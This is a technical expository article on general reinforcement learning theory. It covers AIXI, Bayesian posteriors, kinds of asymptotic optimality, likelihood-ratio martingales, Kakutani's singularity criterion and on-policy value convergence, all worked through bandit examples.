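# Asymptotic exploration and learning in general reinforcement learning agents

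## The agent, the environment and what counts as learning

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how an agent can learn to act by trial and error, with success measured by a numerical reward. Most of its theory assumes an environment with a limited number of states, which the agent can see and can return to after a mistake. General reinforcement learning drops those assumptions. The environment's behaviour may depend on past events or change after a million steps, most of what happens may be hidden from the agent, and a single wrong action may be impossible to undo. Marcus Hutter built the theory from 2000 onwards around an agent named AIXI. Much of the later work studies whether an agent with unlimited time explores enough to identify its environment, or at least to eventually act as well as an agent that knew the environment from the start.

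The theory mostly ignores how much computation an agent needs. With unlimited computing power, chess becomes trivial because a program can search the whole game tree. Acting in an unknown environment is still hard, because computation can't replace experience the agent hasn't had.

### One turn of the interaction

Time runs in steps. At step t the agent chooses an action a_t, and the environment returns a percept e_t, which consists of an observation o_t and a reward r_t between 0 and 1. The history h_{<t} is the record a_1 e_1 … a_{t−1} e_{t−1} of everything before step t. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) gives the example of a robot. Its actions are motor movements and data packets sent over a network, its observations come from cameras and other sensors, and its reward comes from a human supervisor or from a module that checks whether it has reached a goal.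 The agent keeps the whole history because, in general, no shorter summary preserves everything that matters for the future.

A policy π gives a probability π(a | h) for each action a after each history h. It is deterministic if it always puts probability 1 on a single action. An environment ν gives a probability ν(e | h, a) for each percept e after each history h and action a. The letter μ stands for the true environment.

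A policy in this sense covers every possible history, so an agent does not switch policies when it learns. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, point out that a single fixed policy can behave one way on histories shorter than 100 steps and another way on longer ones. Learning then means that the policy's later actions depend, in a useful way, on what happened earlier.

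Together, a policy and an environment determine how likely each history is. The probability of a finite history is the product of all the factors along it:

ν^π(a_1 e_1 … a_t e_t) = π(a_1) · ν(e_1 | a_1) · … · π(a_t | h_{<t}) · ν(e_t | h_{<t}, a_t)

Cohen and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a two-armed bandit, a slot machine with two levers. Arm 1 gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and arm 0 does so with probability 1/3. Otherwise the reward is 0. The agent receives no observations besides these rewards. If it picks an arm by a fair coin toss each time, the history "arm 1, paid; arm 0, not paid" has probability 1/2 · 2/3 · 1/2 · 2/3 = 1/9.

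These products determine a single probability distribution over infinite histories, the history measure ν^π. A claim that something happens "with probability one" is relative to such a measure, so it depends on both the policy and the environment. For example, under a policy that never pulls arm 0, every history containing a pull of arm 0 has probability zero.

The model rests on two assumptions. The first is that the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Together with bounded rewards and the discounting described below, this ensures that every environment has an optimal policy. The second is that the agent is separate from the environment and interacts with it only through actions and percepts. Leike notes that this is accurate for a program playing chess but often false for a machine in the real world, where its computer is a physical part of the environment.

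### Value and effective horizon

An infinite sum of rewards can diverge, so the theory weights the reward at step t by a discount γ_t ≥ 0, chosen so that all the weights have a finite sum. Write Γ_t = γ_t + γ_{t+1} + … for the weight that remains from step t on. The value of policy π in environment ν after history h_{<t} is the expected discounted future reward, divided by the remaining weight:

V^π_ν(h_{<t}) = (1/Γ_t) · E[γ_t r_t + γ_{t+1} r_{t+1} + … | h_{<t}]

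The expectation is under ν^π. The division keeps values between 0 and 1. Without it, as Cohen and colleagues explain, the value of every policy would shrink to zero over time and every asymptotic result would be trivial. The optimal value V*_ν(h_{<t}) is the highest value any policy attains from that history on.

The usual choice is geometric discounting, γ_t = γ^t for a constant γ between 0 and 1. The value is then (1−γ) times the expectation of r_t + γ r_{t+1} + γ² r_{t+2} + …. In the bandit, pulling arm 1 forever has value 2/3, pulling arm 0 forever has value 1/3, and tossing a fair coin at each step has value 1/2.

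The ε-effective horizon measures how far ahead a discounting agent effectively looks. It is the smallest number of steps k for which Γ_{t+k}/Γ_t ≤ ε, so at most a fraction ε of the remaining weight falls after the next k steps. Under geometric discounting the ratio is γ^k. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the condition 0.9^k ≤ 0.01 gives k ≥ ln 0.01 / ln 0.9 ≈ 43.7, so the horizon is 44 steps. If two policies agree for the next 44 steps, their values differ by at most 0.01, whatever they do afterwards.

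This horizon stays at 44 steps however long the agent has been running. With γ_t = 1/t², the horizon for ε = 0.01 grows as roughly 99t, so an agent at step 1,000 looks about 99,000 steps ahead. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, allow growing horizons partly because people also tend to become less short-sighted with age, and partly because whether an asymptotically optimal agent exists at all depends on how the horizon grows.

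### Prior, posterior, mixture and AIXI

The agent does not know μ. It starts from a countable class M of candidate environments and a prior, which gives each candidate ν a weight w(ν) > 0, with the weights summing to 1. The standing assumption is that μ belongs to M. After a history h, Bayes' rule turns the prior into the posterior, which *Exploration Potential* (2016) writes as

w(ν | h) = w(ν) ν(h) / Σ_ρ w(ρ) ρ(h)

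where ν(h) is the probability that ν gives to the percepts in h, taking the actions as given, and the sum runs over all ρ in M. The policy's own probabilities do not appear: they would multiply the numerator and every term of the denominator alike, and so cancel. The agent's choice of an action is no evidence about the environment, only the percept that follows it is.

Suppose M contains just two bandits, the one above and its mirror image with the arms swapped, each with prior weight 1/2. A payout from arm 1 is twice as likely under the original as under the mirror image, so the first one raises the posterior of the original from 1/2 to 2/3. Each payout from arm 1 doubles the odds in favour of the original, and each blank from arm 1 halves them. After ten payouts and four blanks, the odds are 64 to 1.

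The Bayesian mixture ξ is the average of all the candidates, weighted by the prior: ξ(h) = Σ_ν w(ν) ν(h). It is also an environment, and its prediction of the next percept is the average of the candidates' predictions, weighted by the current posterior. Because μ is one of the candidates, ξ gives every finite history at least w(μ) times its true probability. Most of the positive results start from this property, called dominance or "a grain of truth".

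A Bayes-optimal agent follows a policy that maximizes value in ξ. AIXI is the Bayes-optimal agent for the class of all computable environments, with prior weights proportional to 2^{−K(ν)}, where K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes ν. An environment that takes 110 bits to describe starts with about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 100. No computer can run AIXI exactly, and it serves as a theoretical limit.

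*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, describes AIXI as optimal in the sense that no other agent achieves a higher expected reward on average over all computable environments under AIXI's prior. AIXI does not necessarily get the highest reward in each environment. In some computable environments, it stops exploring too early and never reaches the optimal value.

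### Why counting visits does not work

The best-known guarantees in reinforcement learning concern finite Markov decision processes, where the next percept depends only on the action and the current state, which the agent observes. An algorithm like Q-learning estimates the value of an action in a state by trying it there many times and averaging the results. Because the agent has to keep returning to each state, many of the theorems assume ergodicity, meaning that from any state the agent will reach any other in finite expected time.

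The guarantees depend directly on the size of the state space. Leike cites a bound on the total reward an agent loses while learning. Up to logarithmic factors, the bound grows like d·S·√(A·t), where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, t the number of steps, and d the average number of steps it takes to get from one state to another. If S or d is infinite, the bound guarantees nothing.

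One can make any environment fit this form by treating the entire history as the state. The next percept then depends only on the state and the action. But there are infinitely many such states, and the agent visits each at most once, because every step makes the history longer. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (2014) notes that "no history ever repeats", which rules out any method that learns from how often states are visited.

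Cohen and colleagues give an example of an environment that never repeats. It shows no observations and gives a reward of 1 only if the agent's action is the word "prime" or "composite" and correctly describes the number of the current step. An algorithm that keeps separate statistics for each step has no data on a step when it arrives and can't use the data afterwards, because the step never recurs. A Bayesian agent with this rule among its hypotheses can still learn it without the repeated visits to states that a finite process allows, because each reward is evidence about a hypothesis that covers every step.

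The class of computable environments contains, for every number n, a version that follows the prime rule up to step n and then reverses it. Infinitely many of these versions still fit everything the agent has seen, however long it has watched. In a finite Markov decision process, enough visits let the agent rule out alternatives with any desired confidence, but in the general setting some always remain untested, and only the prior limits their weight.

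The second thing lost is the chance to recover. Leike observes that an agent that loses an Atari game can play the same game again, whereas a robot that drives off a cliff may learn nothing further.

### Identifying, predicting and acting well

"Learning the environment" can mean at least three things. The agent might identify the true environment μ, meaning that its posterior concentrates on μ. It might learn to predict the results of its own policy. Or it might come to act optimally from its present position onwards. These three differ greatly in the bandit example.

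Suppose the agent considers two candidates, the true bandit and a rival whose arm 1 also gives a reward with probability 2/3 but whose arm 0 gives one every time. If the agent only pulls arm 1, its percepts are equally likely under both candidates. Its posterior therefore stays equal to its prior, and it never identifies the environment, even though it predicts its own rewards with exactly the right probabilities. Always pulling arm 1 is optimal on the true bandit, but on the rival it loses an expected 1/3 of a reward at every step, and the agent cannot detect this loss from its percepts.

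If an agent tosses a fair coin at every step to choose its arm, its posterior converges to the truth with probability one, because the two history measures are singular under this policy (some event is certain under one and impossible under the other). But its value stays at 1/2 when 2/3 is available. So identification is neither necessary nor sufficient for acting optimally.

Leike distinguishes the last two goals by whether the agent learns the consequences of the actions it takes (on-policy) or of counterfactual actions, the ones it does not take (off-policy). *AIXIjs*, an online introduction with demonstrations by Aslanides, explains that AIXI achieves only the on-policy goal. The value AIXI expects from its own policy converges to that policy's real value, but the real value is not guaranteed to converge to the optimal value, V*_μ.

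### Four kinds of asymptotic optimality

There are several precise definitions of acting optimally in the long run. Let Δ_t = V*_μ(h_{<t}) − V^π_μ(h_{<t}) be the gap between the optimal value and the agent's value at step t. This gap lies between 0 and 1 and is random because the history is random. Lattimore and Hutter introduced the strong and weak notions for deterministic environments, and Leike presents them alongside two others for stochastic environments. Under each definition, the condition must hold for every environment μ in the class.

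| Notion | Condition as t → ∞ |
|---|---|
| Strong | Δ_t → 0 with probability one |
| In mean | the expectation of Δ_t → 0 |
| In probability | for every ε > 0, the probability that Δ_t > ε goes to 0 |
| Weak | (Δ_1 + … + Δ_t)/t → 0 with probability one |

Strong asymptotic optimality implies all the others. Optimality in mean and optimality in probability are equivalent. Because the gap cannot exceed 1, the expected gap is at most ε plus the probability that the gap exceeds ε, and that probability is at most the expected gap divided by ε. Neither weak optimality nor optimality in mean implies the other.

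Three policies for the bandit, all with discount factor 0.9, illustrate the kinds of convergence. They do not illustrate learning, because each already favours arm 1. A learner must also succeed when the arms' payoffs are swapped, so it has to explore.

- **Rarer and rarer random pulls.** At step t the agent pulls arm 0 with probability 1/t, independently of the past. The gap is never more than 1/(3t), so it vanishes and the strong condition holds. As Cohen and colleagues note, what strong optimality requires here is that the probability of choosing arm 1 goes to one. Occasional pulls of arm 0 may continue forever.
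- **Pulls on a fixed schedule.** The agent pulls arm 0 at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Just before each of these pulls the gap is at least 0.1 · 1/3 = 1/30, with certainty, so neither the strong condition nor the condition in mean holds. But each pull adds at most 1/3 to the sum of all gaps. By step 1,024 there have been eleven, the sum is below 4 and the average below 0.004. The weak condition holds.
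- **Long blocks at random.** Block n runs from step 2^n to step 2^{n+1} − 1. At its start the agent chooses arm 0 with probability 1/n and otherwise arm 1, and it keeps to that arm until the block ends. At step one million the chance of being in a bad block is 1 in 19, and it goes on falling towards zero, so the condition in mean holds. Yet 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … is infinite and the choices are independent, so with probability one bad blocks keep coming. Each makes up half of all the steps so far, and at its end the running average of the gap is about 1/6 or more. The weak condition fails.

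Lattimore and Hutter defend weak optimality because they believe an agent can learn the true environment only if it is free to make serious errors for a vanishing fraction of its time. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, allow a tolerance, requiring only that, with probability one, the gap eventually stay below every level greater than a fixed ε. An agent that never quite stops experimenting can meet this standard.

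All of these notions compare the agent with the policy that is best from the history it has reached, not the one that was best from the beginning. Suppose the bandit had a third lever that paid nothing and permanently broke the machine. Once the agent pulled it, every policy would have value 0, including the optimal one, so the gap would be 0 at every later step and the agent would count as optimal in all four senses. Lattimore and Hutter accept this as an apparently unavoidable consequence of learning in environments that do not allow recovery. Regret does reflect the loss, because it compares the agent's total reward with that of the policy that was best from the first step. For this agent, it would grow by 2/3 at every step.

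## When an agent's experience can tell two environments apart

In the bandit example, the policy determined whether the agent could tell the true environment from its rival. In general, this depends on how the true environment's history measure, μ^π, relates to the rival's, ν^π.

Bayes' rule compares the two through a ratio. After a history h, the posterior odds of ν against μ are

w(ν | h) / w(μ | h) = (w(ν) / w(μ)) · (ν^π(h) / μ^π(h))

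The policy's factors cancel, as they do in the posterior, leaving the likelihood ratio L(h) = ν(h)/μ(h). *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021) notes that this works as long as the policy gives positive probability to every action in h. The policy still matters because it determines which histories occur, and therefore which values of the ratio the agent sees.

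### From dominance to singularity

Let P be the true probability distribution over infinite sequences, and let Q be another distribution, which may represent the agent's beliefs or a single alternative to P. Q dominates P if there is a constant c > 0 such that Q(x) ≥ c·P(x) for every finite sequence x. If Q is a Bayesian mixture that includes P, c is P's prior weight. Kim and Lee's agent predicts its future return directly, without a model of the environment, but its predictor must still satisfy a condition of this kind, known as a grain of truth.

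P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability zero under Q also has probability zero under P. These can include events about the whole infinite sequence, such as "the share of ones tends to 1/2". Dominance implies absolute continuity, because the inequality extends from finite sequences to all events.

The reverse fails, as an example from Leike shows. Under Q, a coin is fair. Under P, it shows 1 with probability 2/3 until the first 0 appears, and is fair from then on. After t ones in a row from the start, Q/P is (1/2)^t / (2/3)^t = (3/4)^t, which eventually falls below any positive constant c, so Q does not dominate P. But under P a 0 eventually appears with probability one, and the ratio then stops changing. If the first 0 comes after ten ones, the ratio stays at (3/4)^10 · 3/2 ≈ 0.084. The ratio falls to zero only on the endless run of ones, which has probability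 zero.

Local absolute continuity is a much weaker condition, requiring only that any *finite* sequence impossible under Q is also impossible under P. Leike illustrates the difference with two coins, one showing 1 with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. Both coins give every finite sequence a positive probability, so each is locally absolutely continuous with respect to the other. But the long-run share of ones is at most 1/2 with probability 1 for the second coin and probability 0 for the first.

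The two coins are singular because such an event exists. An infinite sequence is random for a computable measure if it passes every effective statistical test for that measure. *Algorithmic randomness and monotone complexity on product space* (2009) proves Per Martin-Löf's theorem that two computable measures are singular exactly when no infinite sequence is random for both.

Two measures can also be neither absolutely continuous nor singular. *Absolute continuity and singularity of two probability measures on a filtered space* (2008) points out that this case may arise naturally, and an example below shows that an agent's policy can easily produce it.

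### The likelihood ratio is a fair game

Let L_t be the likelihood ratio just before step t, so that L_1 = 1. A new percept e multiplies it by ν(e | h, a)/μ(e | h, a), where h is the history and a the action just taken. The true probability of that percept is μ(e | h, a), so the average factor is

Σ_e μ(e | h, a) · ν(e | h, a)/μ(e | h, a) = Σ_e ν(e | h, a) = 1

Given any history so far, the expected next value of the ratio equals its present value, which makes the ratio a martingale. If ν gives some probability to percepts that are impossible under μ, the sum leaves those percepts out and is less than 1. The ratio then falls on average, which makes it a supermartingale, and the argument below still applies.

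Suppose arm 1 pays with probability 2/3 in the true bandit and 1/3 in a rival one. Each payout halves the ratio of the rival's likelihood to the true bandit's, and each pull without a payout doubles it, so the average factor per pull is 2/3 · 1/2 + 1/3 · 2 = 1. But 300 pulls typically bring about 200 payouts, which leaves the ratio near 2^−100. The average ratio stays at 1 only because of very rare histories with enormous ratios.

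One can also read L_t as the fortune of a gambler who starts with 1 and places bets that are fair under μ, dividing the money among the possible percepts in proportion to ν's probabilities. The gambler's fortune is a martingale under any strategy for such a game. Conversely, Leike proves that every nonnegative martingale with expectation 1 is the likelihood ratio of some measure to the true one.

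Joseph Doob's convergence theorem implies that, with probability one, the ratio converges to a finite limit L_∞. To see why, suppose the ratio kept swinging from below 1/4 to above 1/2. A second gambler could copy the first gambler's bets from each moment the ratio dropped below 1/4 until it next exceeded 1/2. Each completed swing would earn at least 1/4, and an unfinished one could lose at most 1/4. Since the bets are fair, the expected profit cannot be positive, so the expected number of completed swings is at most 1. The same reasoning works for every other pair of levels, so endless oscillation between two levels has probability zero. Growth to infinity also has probability zero, because the average never exceeds 1.

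The evidence may favour a false environment for a while, but it is unlikely to keep favouring it strongly. Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, proves that the probability of L_t ≥ c at infinitely many steps is at most 1/c. For example, the chance that the evidence favours the wrong environment by at least 100 to 1 at infinitely many steps is at most 1 in 100.

### What a limit of zero means

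The Lebesgue decomposition splits ν^π into two parts. For every event A,

ν^π(A) = E[L_∞ · 1_A] + ν^π(A ∩ N)

Here the expectation is under μ^π, 1_A equals 1 on histories in A and 0 elsewhere, and N is a set of histories with μ^π(N) = 0. The first part has density L_∞ with respect to μ^π. The second lies on histories that the true environment almost surely never produces. Avraham-Re'em (2021), in *Equivalence-Singularity Dichotomy in Markov Measures*, describes N explicitly as the set of histories on which the ratio grows to infinity.

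Let Z be the set of histories on which L_∞ = 0. Removing N from Z makes both terms of the formula vanish, so the remaining set has probability zero under ν^π but the same probability as Z under μ^π. Outside Z the density is positive, so every event there with positive probability under μ^π also has positive probability under ν^π. The relation between the two measures therefore depends on μ^π(Z). If μ^π(Z) = 1, they are singular. If μ^π(Z) = 0, μ^π is absolutely continuous with respect to ν^π. Values strictly between 0 and 1 give the mixed case.

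| Relation of the truth P to the measure Q | The ratio Q/P on histories drawn from P |
|---|---|
| Q dominates P | never falls below some fixed c > 0 |
| P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q | has a positive limit with probability one |
| P is locally absolutely continuous with respect to Q | is positive at every finite time, but may tend to zero |
| P and Q are singular | tends to zero with probability one |

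### When the posterior settles on the true environment

Suppose the agent's class M contains μ and countably many rivals, all with positive prior weight. Dividing Bayes' rule through by μ's own term gives

w(μ | h) = 1 / (1 + Σ_{ν≠μ} (w(ν)/w(μ)) · ν(h)/μ(h))

The posterior on μ tends to one exactly when the sum tends to zero. With finitely many rivals, the sum tends to zero when each ratio does, which happens almost surely when each rival is singular to μ under π. With infinitely many rivals, every term can tend to zero while the sum does not, because at any given time some rival far down the list may still have a large ratio.

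The solution is to combine all the rivals into one environment. Let ρ be their average, weighted by the prior and rescaled so that the weights sum to 1. The sum is then (1 − w(μ))/w(μ) times the single ratio ρ(h)/μ(h), which is also a martingale or supermartingale. If every rival is singular to μ under π, then for each ν some event A_ν has probability one under μ^π and zero under ν^π. Because there are only countably many rivals, the intersection of the A_ν still has probability one under μ^π, and it has probability zero under ρ^π. So ρ^π is also singular to μ^π, and its ratio tends to zero. Conversely, if even one rival is not singular, its ratio has a positive limit on a set of histories with positive probability, and on those histories the posterior on μ does not tend to one.

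Therefore, for a countable class, w(μ | h_{<t}) → 1 with μ^π-probability one if and only if ν^π and μ^π are singular for every rival ν in the class. Hutter applies the lumping step to a different kind of learner, which always adopts the single model that gives the shortest description of the data. He uses it to show that, with probability as close to one as desired, the learner eventually chooses only among finitely many models.

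Even if the criterion fails, the posterior on the true environment μ converges to a value above zero with probability one. The agent may remain undecided between μ and some rivals forever, but it almost surely won't rule out μ.

The restriction to countable classes matters. For example, a uniform prior over all possible biases of a coin gives a mixture that assigns probability zero to the share of ones tending to exactly 1/3, although this is certain for a coin with that bias. The same holds for every other bias, so each coin's distribution is singular to the mixture. The agent can estimate the bias ever more precisely, but the exact value always has weight zero.

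For such classes, the usual substitute is another theorem by Doob, which *Improved Bayesian Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) applies to reinforcement learning. If some estimator converges to the true environment, the posterior also concentrates around that environment, for almost every environment under the prior. The theorem gives no guarantee for an exceptional set of environments with total prior weight zero. That set is empty in a countable class where every environment has positive weight.

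### The same two bandits under different policies

Singularity depends on the policy as well as the two environments. For example, the true bandit μ and a rival ν might each have two arms. Arm 1 gives a reward with probability 2/3 in both bandits, while arm 2 gives a reward with probability 1/3 in μ and 2/3 in ν. Pulling arm 1 leaves the likelihood ratio of ν to μ unchanged. Pulling arm 2 doubles the ratio if it gives a reward and halves it otherwise.

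If the agent never pulls arm 2, the ratio is 1 forever and the two history measures are identical.

If the agent pulls arm 2 infinitely often with probability one, then by the law of large numbers blanks outnumber payouts by a growing margin. The ratio tends to zero, and the measures are singular.

Now suppose the agent pulls arm 2 exactly five times and never again. If it sees one payout and four blanks, the ratio stays at 1/8 from then on, so with equal priors the posterior weight of μ stays at 8/9. The measures differ, since five payouts in a row have probability 1/243 under μ and 32/243 under ν, but they are not singular, because every record of five pulls is possible under both.

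The mixed case arises if the agent tosses a fair coin at the start, then always pulls arm 2 if it lands heads and arm 1 if it lands tails. The ratio then tends to zero with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays at 1.

Even an infinite *expected* number of pulls does not guarantee infinitely many actual pulls. Suppose the agent first draws a random number N, which equals 2^k with probability 2^−k for k = 1, 2, 3, …, then pulls arm 2 N times and never returns to it. Each k contributes 2^k · 2^−k = 1 to the expectation, which is therefore infinite, yet the agent stops pulling arm 2 in every run. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (2019) similarly points out that an estimate of an arm's average reward may not converge to the true value even if the expected number of pulls grows without bound.

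### Kakutani's theorem

In these bandits, each pull of arm 2 is equally informative. In general, the difference between two environments can shrink over time, and then one has to add up how informative the actions are rather than just count them.

Shizuo Kakutani solved the problem for independent observations in 1948. Suppose the percept at step t has distribution p_t under P and q_t under Q, whatever happened before, and that both distributions allow the same percepts. The squared Hellinger distance between them is

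H²(p, q) = Σ_e (√p(e) − √q(e))² = 2 − 2 Σ_e √(p(e) q(e))

The squared Hellinger distance H² is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no percept in common. For coins of bias 1/3 and 2/3, it is about 0.114. By Kakutani's theorem, P and Q are singular if the sum of H²(p_t, q_t) over all steps is infinite. If the sum is finite, each measure is absolutely continuous with respect to the other. *Information divergences and likelihood ratios of Poisson processes and point patterns* (2024) notes that "there is no middle ground" between these two cases.

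The proof uses the average of √L_t because the average of L_t under the truth is always 1 here, whether L_∞ is zero or positive. The average of √L_t is the product of the factors 1 − H²(p_s, q_s)/2 over the steps so far. If the terms H²(p_s, q_s) have an infinite sum, this product tends to zero, and L_∞ must be zero with probability one. If the sum is finite, the product stays above some positive number. Because the average of L_t is 1, √L_t cannot maintain its average by taking ever larger values on ever rarer histories, so L_∞ is positive with positive probability. *A characterization of mutual absolute continuity of probability measures* (2024) follows this method closely and extends it to dependent observations.

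Independence then rules out the mixed case. Changing finitely many percepts multiplies the ratio by a positive number, which doesn't affect whether its limit is zero. By Kolmogorov's zero-one law, any event that is unaffected by changing finitely many independent observations has probability 0 or 1.

Suppose a coin is fair under P but shows heads with probability 1/2 + ε_t at toss t under Q. For small ε_t, the squared distance is about ε_t². If ε_t = 1/(4√t), the squared distances are about 1/(16t) and their sum is infinite, so the full sequence of tosses determines whether P or Q is true. If instead ε_t = 1/(4t), the sum is only about 0.10, and some doubt always remains. The share of heads tends to 1/2 in both cases, so its limit can't distinguish P from Q.

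### Observations that depend on the past

An agent's percepts depend on its history and its actions. Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev extended the criterion to this case in the 1970s by replacing each fixed distance with a conditional one. For an agent, the relevant sum is

S = Σ_t H²( μ(· | h_{<t}, a_t), ν(· | h_{<t}, a_t) )

The actions add nothing to S, because the policy chooses them in the same way in both environments. Suppose every percept possible under μ is also possible under ν. Then, on almost every true history, L_∞ is positive if S is finite and zero if S is infinite. If μ produces a percept that has probability zero under ν, the ratio drops to zero at once.

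Johansson, Öberg and Pollicott give a short proof in *Countable state shifts and uniqueness of g-measures*. They track the logarithm of the likelihood ratio of the true environment to its rival, capping each step's change at 1 in either direction. In the true environment, the expected change is never negative, and the sum of the expected change and the expected squared change is within a constant factor of that step's squared Hellinger distance. The squared distances therefore control both the logarithm's steady growth and its random fluctuation, so the logarithm stays finite exactly when the squared distances have a finite sum.

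They apply the criterion to a process with a fading memory, whose symbols are +1 or −1. A symbol i steps back influences the next one with weight a_i. An observer who sees only the new symbols tries to infer whether the entire past was all +1 or all −1. If a_i shrinks like i^(−3/2), the original past's remaining influence after n steps is of order 1/√n, so the squares have an infinite sum and the observer can infer the past with certainty. If a_i shrinks like 1/i², it is of order 1/n, so the squares have a finite sum and no test is infallible.

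When observations depend on earlier ones, S can be finite on some histories and infinite on others, so the mixed case is possible again. In one of Hutter's examples, two environments agree forever if the first observation is 1, but behave like coins with different biases if it is 0. The first observation alone determines whether the agent can ever tell them apart.

Avraham-Re'em shows that the strict alternative still holds for a large class of Markov chains with finitely many states. In these chains, for any two states, the probability of being in the first at one time and the second at another stays above a positive level, provided both times are late and far apart. Such chains do not get stuck in one branch, so a difference that matters in one state keeps appearing.

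### How much exploration is enough

For the two bandits that differ in arm 2, S is 0.114 times the number of pulls of arm 2. S is infinite exactly when the agent pulls that arm infinitely often, however rarely, so pulls at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on are enough. For an agent that explores at random, with probability 1/t or 1/t² at step t, the Borel–Cantelli lemmas determine whether the pulls continue forever.

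*Simple Bayesian Algorithms for Best Arm Identification* (2016) studies how fast the posterior can concentrate on the best arm. The rate depends on each arm's share of the pulls, multiplied by the average evidence that one pull of the arm provides against a rival. Here a pull of arm 2 provides a third of a bit on average, so a likelihood ratio of about 1 to 1,000 takes about 30 pulls. An agent that pulls arm 2 every tenth step reaches that ratio in about 300 steps, while an agent on the doubling schedule makes its thirtieth pull at step 536,870,912.

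If the difference between the environments fades over time, infinitely many pulls may not be enough to tell them apart. Suppose arm 2 gives a reward with probability 1/2 in μ and with probability 1/2 + 1/(4√t) at step t in ν. If an agent pulls it at every tenth step, S is still infinite and the agent's posterior probability of ν goes to 0. On the doubling schedule, S is only about 1/8, so an observer who started from even odds and saw the entire infinite record would still pick the wrong bandit at least 32% of the time.

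Some rivals cannot be ruled out under any policy. For example, if an environment μ has a random first reward whatever the agent does, a rival can give that reward somewhat different odds but agree with μ from the second step onwards. S then has at most one nonzero term. The class of all computable environments contains such a rival for every computable μ of this kind, so no amount of exploration brings the posterior on μ to one. The rival keeps its share of the posterior forever, although its predictions match μ's exactly after the first step.

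## Learning the value of the agent's own policy

If μ belongs to the class, every Bayesian agent eventually predicts the results of the policy it follows. A rival whose predictions match μ's does not make the agent's predictions worse.

### Merging of opinions

Let P be the true distribution over infinite sequences and Q the agent's beliefs. After a finite sequence x_{<t}, their disagreement is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event A:

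D_t = sup_A |P(A | x_{<t}) − Q(A | x_{<t})|

This is the total variation distance between the two forecasts. The event A may concern the next symbol or the entire infinite future. Q merges strongly with P if D_t tends to zero with P-probability one. In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that this happens whenever P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, which means that every event with positive probability under the true distribution P also has positive probability under Q.

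Leike illustrates the theorem with an old puzzle about induction, which asks how someone who has seen finitely many ravens can become confident that all ravens are black. Suppose an observer gives probability 1/2 to the hypothesis that every raven is black, and 1/2 to the hypothesis that each raven is black with probability 0.9, independently of the others. After 50 black ravens, the first hypothesis has probability 1/(1 + 0.9^50) ≈ 0.995. If all ravens are black, this probability and the observer's probability that no raven of another colour will ever appear both tend to 1 as sightings accumulate, although no finite number of sightings can prove that all ravens are black.

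The proof uses a likelihood ratio with the truth on top, f_t = P(x_{<t})/Q(x_{<t}). Under Q this ratio is a martingale. Absolute continuity ensures that it converges to a density f, with P(A) = E_Q[f · 1_A] for every event A. Given x_{<t}, the true forecast is Q's forecast reweighted by f/f_t, so

D_t ≤ E_Q[ |f − f_t| | x_{<t} ] / f_t

For any fixed step n, the numerator is at most E_Q[ |f − f_n| | x_{<t} ] + |f_n − f_t|. As t grows, both terms tend to |f − f_n|, the first because the growing record determines that quantity more and more closely. In the limit, the numerator is therefore at most 2|f − f_n|. This holds for every n, and f_n tends to f, so the numerator tends to zero. The denominator tends to f, which is positive with P-probability one. These limits hold with Q-probability one, and therefore with P-probability one, because P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q.

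Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved a converse in 1994 for beliefs that give positive probability to every finite sequence that can occur. If such a belief Q gives an event A probability zero, it still does so after any of these sequences. So if Q merges strongly with the true distribution P, the conditional probability of A under P must tend to zero as the record grows. But that probability tends to 1 on almost every sequence in A, so A must have probability zero under P.

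The side condition matters because Hutter's shortest-description learner may adopt a model that gives probability zero to what happens next. The learner still merges strongly with every distribution in its countable class, even though its choice of model can keep changing forever.

### From predictions to values

For an agent that follows policy π, the truth is μ^π and the beliefs are ξ^π. The mixture's dominance implies absolute continuity, so by the Blackwell–Dubins theorem the two forecasts merge. The value is the expectation of a quantity between 0 and 1, the normalized discounted reward, and two distributions cannot disagree about such an expectation by more than their total variation distance. Therefore

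|V^π_ξ(h_{<t}) − V^π_μ(h_{<t})| ≤ D_t → 0

with μ^π-probability one. This is on-policy value convergence. It holds for every policy, not just the Bayes-optimal one, and for every discount function, including those with a growing horizon. It does not require ergodicity or repeated visits to a state. Leike's version strengthens a 2005 theorem by Hutter, which established convergence in mean.

The theorem doesn't bound how long the estimate takes to become accurate, but dominance limits the total number of wrong predictions. Suppose the environment is deterministic and the agent always predicts the most likely percept under ξ. Whenever the prediction is wrong, ξ gave the actual percept a probability of at most 1/2, so ξ's probability for the whole record falls by at least half. That probability never falls below the environment's prior weight w(μ), so if the weight is 2^−100, the agent makes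 at most 100 wrong predictions over an infinite run.

The remaining doubt can shrink extremely slowly. Solomonoff's universal mixture, the sequence-prediction counterpart of AIXI's beliefs, gives simpler computable distributions more weight. When it predicts a computable sequence, the probability it gives to a wrong next symbol falls more slowly than any computable function that tends to zero. This happens because the mixture includes distributions that follow the true rule up to step n and then break it. Some enormous numbers n have very short descriptions, so the corresponding distributions keep a relatively large weight until step n.

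Convergence "with probability one" also allows exceptions. Hutter and Andrej Muchnik showed that a universal predictor can fail to converge on a sequence that passes every effective test of randomness for a fair coin. *Limits of Solomonoff Induction* (Saarinen, 2025) extends their argument to other computable measures that satisfy a boundedness condition. These sequences do not contradict the theorem, because together they have probability zero.

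### Where the argument fails for other actions

Suppose arm 1 of a bandit gives a reward of 1 with probability 2/3, and otherwise 0, under both of the agent's hypotheses. Arm 2 always gives a reward of 1 in the true environment and always gives 0 in the rival. The prior assigns probability 0.3 to the true environment and 0.7 to the rival. An agent that always pulls arm 1 correctly estimates the value of its policy at 2/3. It estimates the value of always pulling arm 2 at 0.3, when the real value is 1, and this error never shrinks.

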